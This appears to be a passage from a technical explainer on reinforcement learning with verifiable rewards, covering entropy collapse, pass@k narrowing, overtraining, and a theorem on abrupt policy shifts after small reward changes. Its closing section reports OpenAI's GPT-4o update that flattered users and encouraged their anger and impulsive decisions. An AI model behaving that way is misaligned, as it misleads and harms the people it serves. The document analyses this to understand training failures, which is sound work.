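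They then looked for a relationship between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming problems without a KL penalty or any other control on entropy. At regular intervals they recorded the policy entropy H on the training prompts and the accuracy R on separate test problems. One curve fitted the results closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

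The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Under the formula, accuracy rises toward a maximum of b − a as entropy approaches zero. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 30% at an entropy of 0.7, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero.

The formula fits well even though it has only two constants. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Models trained with any of three reinforcement learning algorithms also followed the same curve. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

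Cui and colleagues describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward. The correlation alone doesn't establish a trade, since entropy would also fall and reward rise if training simply concentrated probability on correct answers. They acknowledge that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data, so the law may not be universal.

Part of the fall in entropy does not depend on what the reward teaches. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes training with random rewards, from which a model can learn nothing useful. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit of the clip lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The upper limit is relative to a token's current probability, so with ε = 0.2 a token at 1% can gain only until it reaches 1.2%, which makes it harder for rare choices to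 become common.

A method that preserves more entropy also does not reliably produce a better model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that they rank differently by accuracy than by entropy. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems when it always picked the most probable token, compared with 77.2% for the best model on that measure. This is a good reason not to treat entropy as a target in itself, though it doesn't contradict the law from Cui and colleagues, who fitted it to runs without entropy controls.

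### Base models overtake trained ones

The most influential argument that RLVR adds no new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR in three domains:

| Domain | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
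| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. On the mathematics tests, the base model overtook it once each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, and the programming and visual results followed a similar pattern. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

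Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's ability limits the trained model's. In their tests, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model assigned them quite a high probability. This perplexity test used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general.

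They also tested whether low entropy alone explained the trained model's lower pass@k. If it did, sampling more randomly should fix the problem. They raised the trained model's temperature, which controls how evenly it samples among tokens, until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training on 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

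Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This result counts against the hope that the penalty will preserve variety. A penalty this weak may leave training far from the exact optimum, but that doesn't explain why adding it lowered pass@128.

### Questions gained and lost

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. One test is ProRL, a training recipe from Nvidia that extends reinforcement learning and uses a KL penalty, changes to the clip and periodic resets of the reference model to try to prevent entropy collapse. Its developers argue that RLVR can substantially expand a model's reasoning in areas where the base model was poorly trained.

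Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared ProRL and other models with the models they were trained from. They recorded which questions each model solved at least once, because two models can have the same pass@k without solving the same questions. Most comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, but the OLMo comparison used 256 and covered only mathematics.

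| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only starting model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. If training had no effect, repeated sampling would still produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers. The imbalance for ProRL is far too large to be due to chance, but the Phi model's could be.

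The counts, however, understate how well ProRL learned to solve new problems, because its starting model had already solved about three quarters of the questions, which left far fewer to gain than to lose. ProRL gained 5.7% of the unsolved questions (48 of 841) and lost 6.8% of the solved ones (175 of 2,563), so the two rates were close. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas such as logic and programming, which fits the developers' argument about poorly trained areas.

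The number of questions a model loses can grow during training. Wu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on an olympiad benchmark at regular checkpoints. At step 30, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder benchmarks, some intermediate checkpoints had gained more questions than they lost, but the final models had not.

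The range of answers also narrowed in models whose word choices became less predictable. In ProRL, average token entropy increased from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO changed in the same way. A developer who monitored only token entropy would have missed the narrowing in both models.

### Fewer solutions or fewer wordings?

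A model can lose some of its methods and still solve every problem, as long as one method still works for each. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the solutions themselves. They sampled 256 solutions per problem, measured how many short character sequences each pair shared, and grouped similar solutions into clusters. They tested models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and others that first learned to imitate a stronger model's traces. The first three tests below used 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the programming test HumanEval used 7-billion-parameter models.

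| Test | Imitation first? | Correct clusters, before and after RL | Incorrect clusters, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | No | 4.4 → 3.3 | 88.2 → 46.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 22.2 → 22.5 | 82.2 → 22.6 |
| AIME 2025 | No | 4.4 → 2.3 | 97.1 → 41.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | 14.4 → 7.0 | 67.2 → 16.5 |
| AMC 2023 | No | 15.1 → 8.0 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| AMC 2023 | Yes | 26.4 → 16.8 | 36.1 → 7.6 |
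| HumanEval | No | 23.6 → 5.8 | 54.4 → 4.6 |
| HumanEval | Yes | 48.9 → 26.6 | 8.4 → 3.5 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the number of incorrect clusters in every case, partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions to sort. The fall in correct clusters is stronger evidence that the model has fewer ways to solve a problem, because a more accurate model produces more correct solutions and so has more chances to show variety. Correct clusters fell in every case except AIME 2024 after imitation, where the number barely changed. The reinforcement-trained model in that row is a ProRL model, and its correct clusters fell by half on AIME 2025.

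These clusters depend on wording, so one method written in two very different ways would count twice. In a second analysis, which depends more on meaning, Matsutani and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the sentences into 2,000 kinds of reasoning step, and counted how often each model used each kind. Reinforcement learning made the drop from common to rare steps about 2.5 times steeper, so the models relied more heavily on a few kinds of step. Together, the analyses are fairly good evidence that the variety of routes shrinks, though neither can directly identify a mathematical method.

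Imitation had the opposite effect, increasing the number of correct clusters on all four tests and spreading the reasoning over more kinds of step. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same Qwen model on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained version scored 40.8% on one attempt and the imitation-trained one 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-trained version scored 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the imitation-trained version 66.9%. Imitation can add solutions that the model would hardly ever have sampled itself, whereas RLVR can reinforce such solutions only if the model produces them during training.

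### Right answers by luck

Guessing can also raise pass@k when k is large. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would be right at least once on about 23% of problems with 256 attempts, and on almost all of them with 8,192. Language models don't pick every number with equal probability, but a base model that tries many different answers may well hit the right one without a valid solution. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for ProRL. The difference is three problems, and it would be unwise to conclude much from it without checking the models' reasoning.

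*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which scores the reasoning as well as the answer. CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem in 2% of attempts, always through faulty reasoning. Its pass@256 would be 99.4%, but its CoT-Pass@256 would be zero. The paper concludes that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k obscures this.

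This objection is sound, but luck probably doesn't account for the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model depended more on luck. The programming results also suggest that luck isn't the full explanation, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

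### Overtraining on solved problems

Everyone in this dispute agrees that training often lowers pass@k at high k. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that this drop shows the model gained no new abilities. Training could teach a model to solve new problems and still reduce the total number it can solve, if the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of old ones.

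Their argument starts with how quickly pass@k saturates. For a problem with success probability p, the benefit of a small increase in p is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 8 training rollouts, giving an estimated success rate of 1/8. At that rate, its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, so more training on the problem can barely improve it. The training can still concentrate probability on the most common solutions, which may make the model worse at solving other problems. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256, although the updates can still improve single-attempt accuracy.

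In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems with at least 7 successes in 8 rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked 976 problems that were not in the training data. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model had solved 70 of those 265 at least once, but by the end only 38 still counted as solved. The trained model also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

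Some of the 38 gains may be due to chance, because a problem with a very low success rate can easily yield no success in one set of 256 attempts and one in the next. Chen and colleagues calculate that five successes after none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the success rate had not changed. Only 3 of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. At some point during training, 11 of the initially unsolved problems reached five successes, so new abilities may have appeared and then faded. On this evidence, RLVR probably teaches models to solve some new problems, but only a small number reliably.

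Their experiment with restricted training is more persuasive. They trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular number of successes in the current 8 rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, but pass@256 tended to fall as the success rate of the training problems rose. The saturation argument concerns each problem separately, so practice on solved problems could still help with unsolved ones. In this experiment, any such help was not enough to offset the narrowing.

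Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, without comparing it to the rest of its group. Standard GRPO would not have worked for this experiment, because it gives every rollout an advantage of zero when the whole group fails. Training with the fixed penalty lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had sampled, which left more probability for all other answers, including correct ones it had not yet produced.

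However, the group with no successes also includes problems the model can sometimes solve. A problem with a 5% success rate yields no successes in 8 rollouts about 66% of the time, even though its pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, allows for this uncertainty. It uses the number of successes in 8 rollouts to estimate how likely each value of p is, then averages the benefit formula over those values. Their main experiments used k = 16 in the formula, which gives a weight of 6.0 to problems with no successes, 2.1 to those with one, 0.66 to those with two and 0.19 to those with three. Problems with four or more successes contribute nothing to the update.

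They combined the gate with W-RF, an existing method that reduces the reward for correct answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Test | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, stopped at 5 epochs | With gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
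| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

With gating, the model kept most of the gain on one attempt and did not fall below the base model at 256 attempts. The ten-point rise on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, and all the results come from a single training run per method, so small differences between columns may be luck. Stopping after 5 epochs recovered much of the lost coverage without a new algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and overtraining may matter less with larger models or more varied data.

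Some of the rise in single-attempt accuracy may come from the model learning where to put its answer rather than from reasoning. If the verifier checks for the answer in a particular place, training also rewards the model for putting it there. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. Part of RLVR's effect is therefore to put existing answers where the grader checks, which makes it harder to describe RLVR as either adding reasoning or merely selecting it.

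### When a narrower model is better

A user who wants one correct answer usually benefits from the narrowing. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts, so training made the model much more consistent across reruns with no measurable loss of coverage.

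On a task of counting animals' legs, which model does better depends on the number of attempts. ProRL solved 28% of questions on one attempt, and its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. The additional questions solved by the starting model are useful only when a program can check each attempt.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues' measure of answer entropy includes wrong answers, so it can fall when a model settles on the same mistake. Someone who checks a result by running the question twice would then see two matching answers and trust them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that more severe entropy collapse is associated with worse calibration, which suggests, but does not prove, that training can increase a model's confidence faster than its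 accuracy.

A model with few ways to solve a problem is at the greatest disadvantage when it is trained further. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, and training can't reinforce a method that no longer appears in the samples, even if the next set of problems requires it. A developer who plans another round of reinforcement learning may therefore do better starting from an earlier checkpoint with slightly lower single-attempt accuracy and a higher pass@256.

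## Why can a small change in the reward change behaviour abruptly?

A further round of training often uses a slightly different reward. Developers might add a small bonus for tidy formatting, retrain the model that scores safety, or start counting users' ratings. Sometimes the new version then behaves very differently from the old one, although its accuracy has hardly changed. Each version may give the same reply in every run, but the change between versions causes problems for people who had got used to the old replies.

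*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. If several behaviors all earn the highest reward (a tied optimum), the reward does not determine which of them the model should use. A tiny change in the reward can then fully determine the choice.

### Smooth values, sudden choices

Suppose a model chooses between two correct answers, A and B, that each earn a reward of 1. Any split between them earns 1 on average, and the model happens to use each half of the time. Its developer then adds a bonus of 0.01 for B. A strict maximizer, meaning an ideal policy that always earns the highest possible expected reward, now has to choose B every time, because A earns 0.01 less. The bonus raises the best achievable reward only from 1 to 1.01, but it changes the split from 50/50 to 0/100. A bonus of 0.0001 would change the split just as much.

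Xu proves a general version of this for text written token by token. The proof begins with the optimal value of a token, Q*(s, a), which is the most reward the model can still collect if it adds token a to the text s and chooses as well as possible from then on. If no reward changes by more than ε, then

$$|Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{old}}(s,a)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, no value can move by more than 0.1. Small changes in the reward therefore produce only small changes in value.

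The set of best tokens, however, can change abruptly. A token that was clearly worse than the best can't join the set after a tiny change in the reward, because the change is too small to close the gap in value. But a token that was tied for best can drop out however small the change is, as A did. An optimal policy chooses only from this set, so it has to stop choosing any token that drops out.

Xu calculates that if a policy divides its probability evenly among m tied tokens and a change in the reward leaves only one of them optimal, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that token. That is half for two tokens and 98% for fifty. The fraction is the same however small the reward change is, so the relationship between reward and policy is discontinuous.

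When there is a single best token, the policy doesn't change until the reward change is large enough to make another token better. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0.995, a bonus of 0.004 for B has no effect, but a bonus of 0.01 makes the policy switch from A to B. The effect of a reward change therefore depends on its size relative to the gap between the best behavior and the runner-up.

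The theorem is also narrower than the phrase "policy cliff" suggests. The proof slightly raises the value of one tied token, leaves the other tied tokens alone, and then finds a reward that would produce those values. This shows that for each tie, some tiny change in the reward breaks it. Many other tiny changes would leave the tie in place. For example, if the developer had given the 0.01 bonus to both answers, the 50/50 split would have remained optimal.

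The jump also loses little under the old reward, where the policy that always chooses B still earns 1. For a single choice, a policy that is optimal for the new reward can lose at most 2ε under the old one, so an ideal policy jumps only between behaviors that scored almost equally under the old reward. If users are worse off, the cause is something the reward didn't measure, such as whether the response followed an instruction about format.

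That reassurance holds only if the reward changes little for every possible reply. A learned reward model may agree closely with its predecessor on the training data but disagree elsewhere. In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Lukas summarizes a mathematical analysis of a related problem, namely which training data guarantee low regret, meaning that the policy the reward model favors loses little of the true reward.

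### Pass-or-fail rewards and ties

A pass-or-fail verifier gives many different replies the same reward. In the earlier recipe question, for example, a model can reach the answer of 750 grams by two calculations, present it in one sentence, with a heading or in a table, and reply in English or Chinese. All 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 kinds of reply earn 1. If a strict maximizer used them equally and a developer then added 0.01 to the reward for one kind, it would switch entirely to that kind, moving 92% of its probability.

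The instability comes from successful answers receiving equal scores. Wherever two successful routes through the text diverge, the next tokens are tied as well, so ties occur all along the way. Xu rules out the sudden step from 0 to 1 as the cause. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so its possible outputs form a finite set, and every reward function on a finite set is continuous in the technical sense.

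Xu's framework requires a discount factor below 1, which doesn't quite match how developers use these rewards. With a discount, a long correct reply is worth less than a short one. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 at the start if it comes after 100 tokens and 0.33 if it comes after 110. GRPO, as described earlier, applies no discount, so the two replies tie. The argument for a single choice between complete replies needs no discount, so the mismatch looks easy to fix.

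Learned reward models, however, give scores such as 0.812 and 0.813, so exact ties are probably rare and near-ties common. Without exact ties, the theorem's claim about arbitrarily small changes doesn't apply, but a change only slightly larger than the gap between two scores would still reverse their order.

### Entropy regularization and its price

Entropy regularization is a standard way to make the change in behaviour more gradual. It favours policies that spread their probability across options. The objective is to maximize the reward plus α times the policy's entropy, where α is a temperature set during training. For a single choice, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(reward/α).

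At α = 0.1, the bonus of 0.01 makes B e^0.1 = 1.105 times as likely as A. The split moves from 50/50 to only 47.5/52.5. Xu proves that the probability that moves, at any point in the text, is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

For one-step choices γ is 0, and the bound is the reward change divided by twice the temperature. Here that is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and the actual shift of 0.025 is well within it. The bound weakens quickly over long texts. With γ = 0.99 it is 5, which is no constraint because a policy can't shift more than a total probability of 1.

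The price is that the policy also spreads probability over wrong answers. Suppose that besides A and B there are 1,000 wrong options worth 0. Each correct answer has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and each wrong one has a weight of 1. Together the wrong options take 1,000/(44,053 + 1,000), or about 2% of the probability. A strict maximizer would never choose them. Other temperatures give a different bargain:

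| Temperature α | Split between A and B after the bonus | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 47.5 / 52.5 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 45.0 / 55.0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 26.9 / 73.1 | practically 0 |

A temperature of 0.05 looks like an excellent compromise here only because there are so few possible wrong replies. A 100-token reply with ten choices for each token has 10^100 possible versions. To keep errors at 2% with that many wrong replies, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.0043. The 0.01 bonus would then move the split to 9/91, and most of the smoothness would be lost.

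The KL penalty avoids much of this problem because it rewards staying close to a reference model instead of spreading probability evenly across replies. Wrong replies that the reference model hardly ever gave remain rare. Xu points out that the penalty also breaks ties in favor of whatever the reference model already preferred. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exact optimum described earlier. This optimum has the same exponential form, so the one-step bound above also holds for the KL penalty, with β in place of α.

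The protection this gives depends on β. When β is 0.1, the bonus again multiplies the odds of B by 1.105. When β is 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1 and Xu also used, the bonus multiplies the odds by e^10. A 50/50 split then becomes 99.995% to 0.005% in favour of B, which is practically indistinguishable from a discontinuous jump.

A small coefficient β may also make a model's outputs less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the ideal policy, which would give only correct replies, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. It predicts that training with a small β will push such a network towards the accurate policies it can reach, and that these tend to concentrate on a handful of outputs. The prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't indicate which values of β are too small for a given model.

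### A changed prompt is a different problem

Xu suggests that these instabilities explain sudden changes in style or safety after a minor change to "the reward model or prompt", but the theorem covers only changes to the reward. It compares the optimal choices before and after the reward changes, with the text the model has received so far held fixed. When a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the input changes but the reward does not. A deployed model's weights are fixed, and the reward no longer plays any part in how it computes its reply.

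The entropy bound limits how far training on two similar rewards can separate the replies to one prompt, but not how much the replies to two different prompts can differ. A policy could therefore change very little when its developer adjusts the reward and still treat the two customers differently. Conversely, a model that jumped to B after retraining might give B for every paraphrase of the question. It would also be more consistent across reruns than the old model, which gave A and B equally often.

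Ties may still indirectly make a model sensitive to how a prompt is worded. If two behaviors earn the same reward, training could favor one for some wordings and the other for others. This conjecture about how a network generalizes is plausible, but nothing in the proof supports it.

### Trained networks can be slower or more sensitive

Even for changes to the reward, the theorem describes ideal policies, which training may not reach. The model discussed earlier solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, by trial and error 30% of the time, and otherwise fails. If trial and error earned a bonus of 0.01, a strict reward maximizer would use only trial and error.

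Under the basic policy-gradient rule, each strategy is reinforced in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.903, so this product is 0.6 × 0.097 = 0.058 for algebra and 0.3 × 0.107 = 0.032 for trial and error. Algebra's lead therefore grows despite the bonus for trial and error. With repeated updates, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the lead keeps growing until the model fails in fewer than 1% of attempts. At that point algebra is about three times as common as trial and error, which needs several hundred more updates to catch up. A developer who stopped training before then would conclude that the bonus had no effect.

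*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a similar detour occurs in a model with one best reply (worth 1), a slightly worse one (worth 1 − 3ε) and many worthless ones. If the model starts twice as likely to give the slightly worse reply as the best one, training first increases that reply's lead. The expected reward rises throughout this phase, so the problem is not visible in the reward curve.

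GRPO can have the opposite fault and exaggerate a small bonus, because the standard deviation it divides by becomes tiny when all the attempts are correct. With 8 rollouts and a bonus of 0.01 for B:

| Group | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 3 B, 2 wrong | +0.57 | +0.59 | −1.73 |
| 4 A, 4 B | −1.00 | +1.00 | none |

While some attempts still fail, the bonus has little effect. Once they all succeed, GRPO penalizes A as heavily as it would penalize four wrong answers in a group of eight. Without the division, the advantages would have been only −0.005 and +0.005. So a bonus that seemed harmless for most of a training run could start to dominate training late in the run, when the model reliably solves its training problems. Behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if the model isn't a strict maximizer.

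Some experimental evidence suggests that the scaling matters. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model, whose small score differences may be mostly noise. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The number of distinct replies on a test of novelty rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28. Dropping the division made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of exactly 0 or 1, as the arithmetic would suggest, because such rewards never differ by a small amount.

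*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) ran into the same issue while training models to recommend items. One of the rewards it tested was the fraction of people who had named an item, so a single vote out of 40 could earn the same advantage as a unanimous choice. In one model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, so training had more or less broken the policy. Another model trained normally with this reward once the researchers also controlled the length of its lists. They describe the amplification as a worst case, but still settled on a reward of 0 or 1 because the division can't amplify it nearly as much.

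### Experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model

Xu tested the theory on a large model, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text. After some supervised training, the model went through reinforcement learning on three classes of prompts: safety, human values and general requests. A separate reward model scored the replies in each class.

Model-1 and Model-2 used the same data in the same proportions, and the same reward models for human values and general requests. Only the safety reward model differed, by what Xu calls a slight modification. Yet the two models performed very differently on a range of out-of-distribution safety and human-values benchmarks. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its benchmark results also differed considerably from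 Model-1's.

The pattern is interesting, but it doesn't demonstrate a cliff. Xu doesn't quantify the modification to the safety reward model. The theorem measures a change by its largest effect on any reply, and a reward model that is almost unchanged on average might still have its scores reversed on many borderline requests. One comparison also can't distinguish a cliff from a steep slope. That would require repeating the training with smaller and smaller modifications. If the difference between the trained models shrank along with the modifications, there would be no cliff.

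The removal of the 200 prompts tests something else again. For training with several rewards, Xu's theory assumes that the model combines them into one effective reward,

$$R_{\text{eff}}(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,R_k(s,a)$$

where the weight w_k(s) expresses how relevant reward k is to the text s. The proofs hold these weights fixed while the rewards change. Removing prompts leaves the reward models alone and, if anything, changes the weights. The prompts may well have had more influence than their number suggests, because they lay on the boundary where helpfulness and harmlessness pull in opposite directions. But that is an argument about influential data.

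Ordinary variation between training runs might also explain part of the differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that comparing two recipes without running the same recipe twice assumes that the noise is zero. Xu describes one trained model for each condition and gives no spread across seeds. Two software frameworks did produce similar training curves and final performance, which is some reassurance, though it is hard to know how much without the numbers.

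Other studies indicate how much results usually vary between runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a spread of about 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones for an 8-billion-parameter agent. Two runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, where they differed by 4.0.

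A model's behaviour can vary more between training runs than its accuracy does. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter programming models with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.5 points for single-attempt accuracy but reached 3.3 points for the rates of particular kinds of failure. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on its reasoning. Three runs with the same accuracy reward, differing only in seed, gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign of the effect changed. The variation between these runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards the study compared.

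These figures give a rough estimate of how large a difference in Xu's comparison would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, two single runs will differ by more than 2.8 points about 5% of the time by chance alone. If it is 3.3 points, the threshold rises to about 9. Safety and human-values benchmarks measure behaviour, so the larger figure is probably the better guide. Large shifts on many benchmarks at once would still be hard to attribute to chance, unless the benchmarks all depend on the same trait, such as a general readiness to refuse.

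Xu's *The Policy Cliff* acknowledges that its theory lacks systematic empirical validation, and suggests that noise in training could push a policy from one tied behavior to another. If so, ties would cause part of the variation between seeds, and that variation would not just make the effects of ties harder to measure. Nobody has yet measured how much of the variation comes from ties, which would take several seeds for each reward and a way to count the ties.

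### A sycophantic update and some goblins

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case in a deployed model. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

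The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable replies, so the new reward probably amplified the shift.

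When two replies score nearly the same, two changes to the reward that have no effect separately can change behaviour when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.80 on the primary reward and 0.60 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.75 and 0.90. Moving 8% of the total weight to user ratings leaves the frank reply ahead, at 0.784 to 0.762. Moving another 8% puts the flattering reply ahead, at 0.774 to 0.768. A model that strictly maximizes reward would therefore switch completely to the flattering reply when a developer combined the changes, and testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

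It is much less certain that this is what happened. OpenAI doesn't report how large the changes to the reward were, and it changed other things at the same time. It also found that user memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, an effect that may be unrelated to the reward. The shift could have built up gradually during training and still looked abrupt to users, who went from one finished version to the next in a day. OpenAI's account is good evidence that modest-looking changes can combine into a large change in behavior, but weak evidence that the change was discontinuous.

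OpenAI's tests before the release show why such a change is easy to miss. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A developer who tracks only what the reward and existing evaluations measure is unlikely to notice a switch between behaviors that score about the same.

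A later case developed much more slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with later models. OpenAI traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other replies to the same problem.

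The reward made the words more common, some of the resulting replies went into the data for later supervised training, and that training made the words more common still. No single step looks abrupt, but small preferences in a reward can evidently grow into conspicuous habits through repetition alone.

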